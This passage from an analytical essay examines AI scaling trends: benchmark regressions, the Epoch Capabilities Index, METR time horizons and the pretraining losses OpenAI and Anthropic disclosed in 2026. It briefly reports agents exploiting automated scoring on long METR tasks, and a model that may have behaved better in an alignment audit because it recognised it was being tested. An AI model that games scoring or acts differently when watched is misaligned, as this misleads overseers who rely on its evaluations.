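Correlation can also make the formula underestimate how many steps a model can complete. If half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98%, the average is 98.95%, for which the formula gives 66 steps. But the model would complete about 111 steps half the time, because it fails early on the hard tasks and continues much longer on the easy ones.

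Recovering from errors has a larger effect. A model that fails at 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those failures has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can work ten times as long before failing, with no improvement in p. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such corrections. Telling models to check their own work did not fully stop errors from causing more errors. They also warn that real tasks involve many possible actions of unequal difficulty, and often more than one correct plan.

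The team's final experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get past six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the formula's assumptions, these results correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that would barely show on an ordinary benchmark. But the two models differ in training methods and in how much they compute before answering, so the fivefold gap does not measure the return on training compute.

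### Where the logarithm fits

Accuracy on a single test rises roughly with the logarithm of compute only in the middle of its range. The Apple formula makes it possible to say how wide the middle is. Differentiating it shows that a small percentage increase in compute raises accuracy in proportion to

−Q ln Q

Q is the test score rescaled so that random guessing gives 0% and a perfect score gives 100%. A given percentage increase in compute raises Q most when Q is 37%. The gain stays within a fifth of that maximum while Q is between 16% and 62%, or raw scores between about 37% and 72% on a test with four options. When Q reaches 95%, the same percentage increase in compute raises it only 13% as much as at the peak.

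The range of compute covered by the nearly straight part depends on α. It spans a factor of about 870, or almost three tenfold increases, when α is 0.2, and a factor of about 90 when α is 0.3. A forecaster who extends the line further will overestimate scores near the top of the scale. Fitting a line to scores near chance will usually lead to forecasts that are too low.

The log-probability of the correct answer is a more dependable measure than accuracy. According to Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, this measure improves smoothly in Delphi even below about 10²¹ FLOP, where accuracy stays near chance. Over a short range, the improvement can look logarithmic in compute, for the same reason that loss can. Scores that require a long answer to be entirely correct fit a logarithm poorly, since they stay near zero and then climb fast. The length of tasks a model can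 complete also fits poorly if errors keep shrinking, because it should then grow as a power of compute.

These findings come from pretrained models that used at most 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fiftieth of Ord's figure for GPT-4. Within that range, the average score over many tests is likely to grow with the logarithm of compute for longer than the score on any single test. Each test's scores follow an S-curve, and harder tests reach the steep section at higher compute. If the tests' difficulties are evenly spread, the average of these curves is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The average keeps rising this way only while it includes tests that the best models have yet to master.

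## Comparisons of released models on benchmarks

The controlled experiments use models much smaller than the largest ones companies sell. To study those larger models, researchers collect released models, estimate the compute used to train each one, and fit a curve of benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute. This method is called observational because nobody designed the models to isolate the effect of compute. Scores rise with compute, often along a nearly straight line. But newer models tend to have more compute, better methods and more post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), so the slope of that line reflects the combined effect of all three.

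### Fitting scores to compute

In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI pooled published results from models whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Owen's predictions for a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 points for a score that combined many tasks and 18 points for single tasks. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a few common factors account for most of the variation in scores. Within a family of models, these factors rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more capability than others from the same compute.

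*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applied the method to far more models. It used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mainly from a public leaderboard for open models that closed in March 2025, and over 2,000 new ones. Instead of the average score at each level of compute, it estimated a ceiling that only about 2% of models exceed. The ceiling is an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute:

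ceiling = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest score, H is the total rise above it, and a and b set where the rise begins and how steep it is. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

The best score at each level of compute would have been a worse target, because a single unusual model can determine it. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83%, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. A real improvement in method would normally spread to other models, so the study treats an isolated high score as a possible sign that the model was trained on the test.

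To see whether the ceilings lasted, the study divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and checked each fit against the next period. The share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six tests: BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The ceiling moved somewhat on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and kept rising on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the study estimates attainable scores of 83% on IFEval and 54% on MATH Level 5.

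IFEval and MATH Level 5 were also the two tests on which post-training raised scores most. Developers can raise these scores substantially without a larger pretraining run, so a table of attainable scores by compute goes out of date quickly. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Some of this rise came from compute, because developers trained later models of that size on more text.

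The 7,000 evaluations provide less evidence about compute than their number suggests, because most models on the leaderboard are modified versions of someone else's pretrained model, and all versions of one base model have the same pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 of these models, and just 26 base models have ten or more versions in any period. The largest of these base models have about 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of Ord's figure for GPT-4.

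The study also looked at closed models from the leading companies. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, while their scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition did not. Closed models are a weak basis for any regression, however, because, as Epoch AI has noted, compute data for them are much scarcer, especially for recent models.

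### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Any single test eventually stops distinguishing between good models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index combines them using item response theory, a method examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams.

The starting point is a table of scores with many gaps, since nobody runs every model on every test. Epoch gives each model a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. It assumes that

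expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how steeply the score rises with capability around that point. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

Because some models take more than one test, Epoch can put all the models on one scale. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy test, and models B and C score 27% and 50% on a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 10 points above A and C is 10 points above B, so C is 20 points above A even though they never took the same test. In practice, Epoch estimates the slopes together with the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties, and reports a range of plausible values for each model.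 It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Rearranging the formula shows what an ECI point measures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s(c − d)

The left side is the log-odds of success, where p is the expected score. Each additional ECI point therefore raises the log-odds on a benchmark by a fixed amount, equal to that benchmark's slope. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which multiplies the odds of success by about 5 on WeirdML and 67 on ARC-AGI.

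If a tenfold increase in compute always adds 10 ECI points, then on a test with a slope of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72, so the odds grow as compute to the power 0.43. A straight line when the ECI is plotted against the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in the odds, and the line is straight partly because of the scale Epoch chose.

Some of the regularity is real, however. Epoch's model makes no assumption about compute or release dates, and one set of capability scores has to fit dozens of tests at once. *Prescriptive Scaling* offers some support for using a single scale. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation across its six tests, but only the first rose clearly with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability unless a test is too easy or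 too hard. In effect, it defines equal steps in capability as steps that add equal accuracy in the middle range of a test.

### The trend in the index and its break

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis went back to late 2021, where the estimates are much less certain. In both analyses, the pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but the date and size of the change depend on which models are included.

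In November 2026 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was largely an acceleration at one company. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took over the frontier, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

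Epoch's scores allow a rough check. The table compares models at the start and end of each period.

| Developer | Models | Dates | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | July 2023 to October 2024 | 119.5 to 134.3 | 12 |
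| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 134.3 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

The dates fit nostalgebraist's account well. OpenAI's change looks larger than twofold here, but it includes a jump of almost 14 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic's last rate is uncertain, because Epoch's ranges for the two models allow for about 16 to 30 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a similar change on Anthropic's internal version of the index, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8.

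METR offered a different explanation in a report on Anthropic that month. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist objects that nobody explained OpenAI's similar speed-up that way, since coding agents were too weak in 2024. This is a good objection, but explaining Anthropic's break by large-scale reinforcement learning has a gap as well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break, so the explanation works only if the large-scale reinforcement learning came some months later. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and under either one, a chart of the index by date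 doesn't show how much a larger pretraining run improves capabilities.

### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure has a more natural unit, the time people need to complete a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-curve to the agent's success rate against the time people need. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

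The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−s(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the horizon, t is the human time and s is the slope. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore a log-odds scale as well, but its difficulties come from people instead of from other models' scores.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster.

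In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, which began in 2019, and every 130.8 days for models since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for the post-2023 period as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It also gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth, too, sped up in October 2024, by 40%.

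These are trends over time, because METR fits the horizon to release dates, not compute. A doubling every 129 days is about a sevenfold increase each year. If training compute was growing fourfold a year, as Ord estimates, then the horizon increased 26-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Measured this way, capability would appear to grow faster than compute, while on the ECI progress over the same years looks linear. Neither trend shows how much of the improvement the added compute caused.

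### When the tests run out

*Prescriptive Scaling* also examined an older version of the public leaderboard. By the third of four periods, all six of its tests had saturated, meaning that the best models had stopped pulling ahead. MMLU was the only test on which more compute still clearly raised the best scores. The other five were too old or had leaked into the training data, so a regression on them would wrongly suggest that compute had become almost useless. *Prescriptive Scaling* also checked for leaks in a newer mathematics test, AIME 2025, by comparing it with an earlier one across 90 models, and found no clear sign of inflated scores.

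The ECI postpones the problem, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. METR's tasks are harder to replace, since people have to spend many hours on each to establish how long it takes. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited the scoring.

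Forecasters have tried to extend the horizon by estimating it from a model's ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR finds that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. But a gap this large means a horizon inferred from benchmarks is a poor guide to how long a job a customer can delegate.

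### Compute and the calendar

A model's score can rise without more pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, DeepSeek-R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pretrained network. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress at the pre-2024 rate, and would raise a score of 50% to 80% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI. Both models have the same pretraining compute, so a regression of scores on pretraining compute would place them at the same point on the horizontal axis. Updates to a model can also raise its score, as when DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 149.2 in April 2026 to 155.2 in August under the same name.

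Larger models don't always score higher either. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest chat model yet, scores 137.6, five points below the reasoning model o1 from two months earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before March 2026. If that is right, OpenAI's gain of more than 25 ECI points over that period came mainly from other sources, including reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning.

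When compute and methods improve together, a regression on compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points and better methods add 8 points a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, it adds 6 points a year. The index then rises by 14 points a year in total, as it has since 2024. The regression would attribute all 14 points to compute and estimate that a tenfold increase adds 23 points, more than twice the true figure.

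Errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line, which biases the slope downward. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, and true compute typically varies by a factor of ten, the slope is about 19% too low. This offsets only a small part of the upward bias in this example.

Adding the release date to the regression helps if there are enough recent models trained with little compute. But many small recent models learned from the output of larger ones, so their own compute understates the compute needed to make them. The apparent pace of improvement in methods also depends heavily on the analysis. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on how one averages the same data.

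It is better to compare models of different sizes in one family, because their developer trained them at about the same time, with similar methods and on roughly the same amount of text. Compute is then proportional to the number of parameters. The table makes this comparison for three families of open models, using Epoch's scores.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in compute | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
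|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 3 billion | 6 times | 87.3 to 107.2 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 to 32 billion | 11 times | 107.2 to 119.2 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 10 times | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 9 times | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 6 times | 125.5 to 129.0 | 5 |

The gain from a tenfold increase in compute shrinks as the models improve, which suggests that returns within a family are worse than logarithmic even on a log-odds scale. But the ranges around these scores are wide. Epoch's range for the smallest Qwen model runs from 63 to 99, and its ranges for the two largest Llama models overlap. The extra compute in these comparisons also went only into larger models, which is less efficient than increasing both model size and the amount of training text. Still, an investor who relied on the frontier trend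 of 23 points per tenfold increase would expect two to five times the gain from either step in the Llama 3.1 family.

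## Loss figures disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic for successive models

Companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their largest models, so outsiders have had to judge progress at that scale from benchmark scores and rumour. In late 2026 OpenAI released its figures, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Loss was still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Several of the models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities.

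### The reported slowdown

By the end of 2024, many people in the field thought pretraining was slowing down. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and no model released since then had clearly gained from a much larger pretraining run. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason before they answer. Caputo worried that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would remain the route to better models.

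GPT-4.5 seemed to settle the matter in February 2025, when it scored below the older reasoning model o1 despite its size.

Talk of a slowdown mixed up two possibilities. Loss might have stopped falling as fast as the scaling laws predict, or it might have kept falling while users noticed little benefit. Only the companies could tell which, and OpenAI's figures now favour the second for GPT-4.5. Its loss was 0.876, clearly below the 0.904 of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024. Pretraining had improved the model's predictions, but reinforcement learning was improving test scores faster.

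### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the losses on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his rounded values for the early models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives more precise values for several later models. The table adds the perplexity that each loss implies.

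| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

All these losses are less than half of what the Chinchilla formula gives for large models, because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than web text. The formula's constants therefore don't apply to these losses.

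Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further "transformative capabilities" should appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. That range includes 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2, but nothing special should happen there because a model's loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer.

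Pachocki's claim about mathematics describes past results but doesn't show that the loss was responsible for them. The models that produced those results had also gone through far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4. His claim about the next range is a forecast, but "transformative" is so vague that almost any strong model could seem to confirm it. Pachocki also says that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity. If so, even an accurate measurement of loss leaves out the benefit of reasoning.

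### How sharp the break was

Two days after the post, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

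At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. At the old one, the same fall would take more than five years.

The comparison is less dramatic with the right starting point. Loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, based on the release dates Epoch AI uses. The slow trend line averages that rapid fall with the long, flat period that followed. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, about a quarter of METR's rate for 2026.

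The 2026 rate can't last, since a loss of 0.761 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years. But OpenAI would reach Pachocki's next range in 2027 at either the 2026 rate or the slower average rate since GPT-4. Its internal model's loss is 0.032 above the top of that range, a gap that would take between two and three months to close at the 2026 rate and about nine months at the average rate.

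### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, which gw argues METR should have treated as the default hypothesis and was wrong to leave out of its report. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems and then scale up in several overlapping steps, using computing capacity it had built up in the meantime.

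GPT-4.5 fits this explanation well. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4.5's loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore already reach this loss in early 2025, but then returned to models that predicted text less well. At least part of the flat stretch reflects what the company chose or managed to release, and is weak evidence of what pretraining could achieve.

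Catching up could involve better methods as well as larger runs. Pachocki seems to credit methods for much of the fall in loss, since overfeed.news reports that he thinks a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss figures don't show whether the fall will continue at this rate. It should slow once the backlog is gone if gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of research at once, but it could stay fast if there is another round of such advances.

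The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase, which mentions his comment, calls this unlikely but possible and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the break, because OpenAI tested every model on the same text and luck would have to favour one new model after another. But a small sample from one company's code could still be unrepresentative.

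A change of tokenizer may also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.958 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of nearly 6%. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, pretraining progressed more before 2026 than the graph shows. The break would then be smaller but would not disappear, because the steep fall came among much later models.

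A change in the training text could exaggerate the fall more, because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it hardly improves on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as evidence from a closed company that pretraining still works, and expects some future gains to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to train on. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would show how much of the fall is specific to code.

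### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling experiments in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses. The table shows these losses as 机器之心 reports them, along with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" in the table is the informal name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

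| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
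| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's much lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models predict better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says that readers can compare the slopes, but slopes depend on the units. If one company averaged its loss over tokens and the other over bytes, with four bytes to a token, a loss of 0.904 per token would be 0.226 per byte, and any fall would look four times as steep per token. Readers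 can still compare when each curve bends and by what factor its slope changes.

Anthropic's curve bends much less than OpenAI's. 机器之心's own figures for released models show a milder downturn in 2026 than the sharp one it describes. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in the autumn, it fell by 0.013, a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Ending with the November internal model raises the second rate to 0.043, but this overstates the recent trend because the first model's date includes the delay before release and the second's does not. The August internal model already had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later.

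METR reached a similar view after Anthropic's disclosure. Techkoll reports that, in METR's assessment, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before. This favours gw's explanation, because a pretraining breakthrough that reached the whole industry in early 2026 should have bent Anthropic's curve more.

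### Loss and capability come apart

Kaplan mainly objects that a limit based on loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. In Anthropic's table, three successive Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the third scores 10.5 AECI points higher than the first.

OpenAI's models are further apart. The next table adds their scores on Epoch's index. These come from an edition compiled around the end of 2025, so a few differ slightly from Epoch's later data.

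| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | Epoch's own ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | – |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rises by 22 points while the loss changes by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but the result doesn't depend on its version of the index. Epoch AI ranks the models in the same order, and its range for GPT-4.5, about 131 to 139, lies entirely below its ranges for o1 and o3.

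Loss is still informative about capability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make the fairest comparison, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. That gain equals roughly a year and a half of frontier progress at the pace before reasoning models, which suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because o1 had already come out.

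The rate of 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss does not hold for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 below GPT-4o's, which at that rate would add 51 points. Adding these and the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o to GPT-4o's score gives a predicted AECI of about 200, but Anthropic measured 176.4. Part of the gap may come from the test conditions, because Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Lower loss may also bring fewer points as models improve, or the gains from pretraining and reasoning may overlap. OpenAI's models may also have improved less at general prediction than at predicting code, as Ord's doubt and the changing share of code would imply.

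The missing 24 points are one sign of a puzzle that METR addressed on 5 December. OpenAI's loss bent sharply in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from using additional output tokens to write out more reasoning or take more steps. Both indexes let models use as many tokens as they need, so models that use tokens better can score higher even while base-model loss stays flat, as OpenAI's did from 2024 to 2025.

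The hypothesis explains the first half of the record better than the second. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, its ECI scores began to rise faster but its loss did not fall faster, as the hypothesis predicts. Later, loss began to fall quickly while the scores stayed on trend, so if the hypothesis is right, the gains from token use must have slowed at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing capacity from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, or if it had already made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is plausible, but METR calls it only a possible explanation, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

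Anthropic's recent models are further evidence that both pretraining and other sources of improvement matter. Fable 5.2 and the August internal model differ by only 0.001 in loss but by 3.6 AECI points, a gap that pretraining loss can hardly explain. The November internal model's loss is 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, and it scores 6.9 AECI points higher. Both companies were still gaining from pretraining at the end of 2026, although a good part of each new model's advantage came from elsewhere.

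Stronger pretraining may also bring benefits that a capability index doesn't measure. Anthropic ran an automated audit on four models that went through post-training together, with lower scores meaning less misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, ordered from weakest to strongest pretraining. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit.

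Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can manipulate loss. They can make it look worse, without harming the finished product, by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or formatting the test text differently from the training text. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed such settings between generations, even for ordinary reasons, some of the movement in the curves reflects those changes. A shift of 0.002 could easily arise this way, but the fall of 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be much harder to produce.

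### Why the curves don't give a scaling exponent

Both companies plotted loss against time, and neither published the compute used for each point, so readers can't tell from the figures whether loss followed a power law, a logarithm or something else.

Even if we assume a power law, we can learn little from the losses without knowing the floor. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applied to losses on OpenAI's code. To find how many times more effective compute GPT-6.2 Astra had than GPT-4, we would divide GPT-4's reducible loss, the part above the floor, by Astra's and raise the result to the power 1/0.178. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation.

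| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Implied increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.761 | about 3 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.261 | about 13 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.111 | about 120 times |

A threefold increase in more than three and a half years is implausibly small, so the floor is probably well above zero. It must also be below the internal model's 0.732, and below 0.68 if Pachocki's next range is reachable. The calculation can't narrow it to a single value, because anything between about 0.5 and 0.65 gives a believable history. This uncertainty also affects the value of further investment, since GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.261 of reducible loss left if the floor is 0.50 but only 0.111 if it is 0.65.

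Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help, but successive models also differ in their methods and training text. These differences probably have a large effect, since Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. To estimate an exponent at this scale, a company would have to publish losses for models of several sizes trained with the same methods, as the Chinchilla team did for much smaller models.

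## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on running the model

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is much more capable because it uses more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Accuracy has risen roughly with the logarithm of each, over ranges of a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. In OpenAI's charts, it rose about twice as fast with inference compute as with RL compute. However, a company pays for training once and for inference every time the model is used.

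### The first public curves

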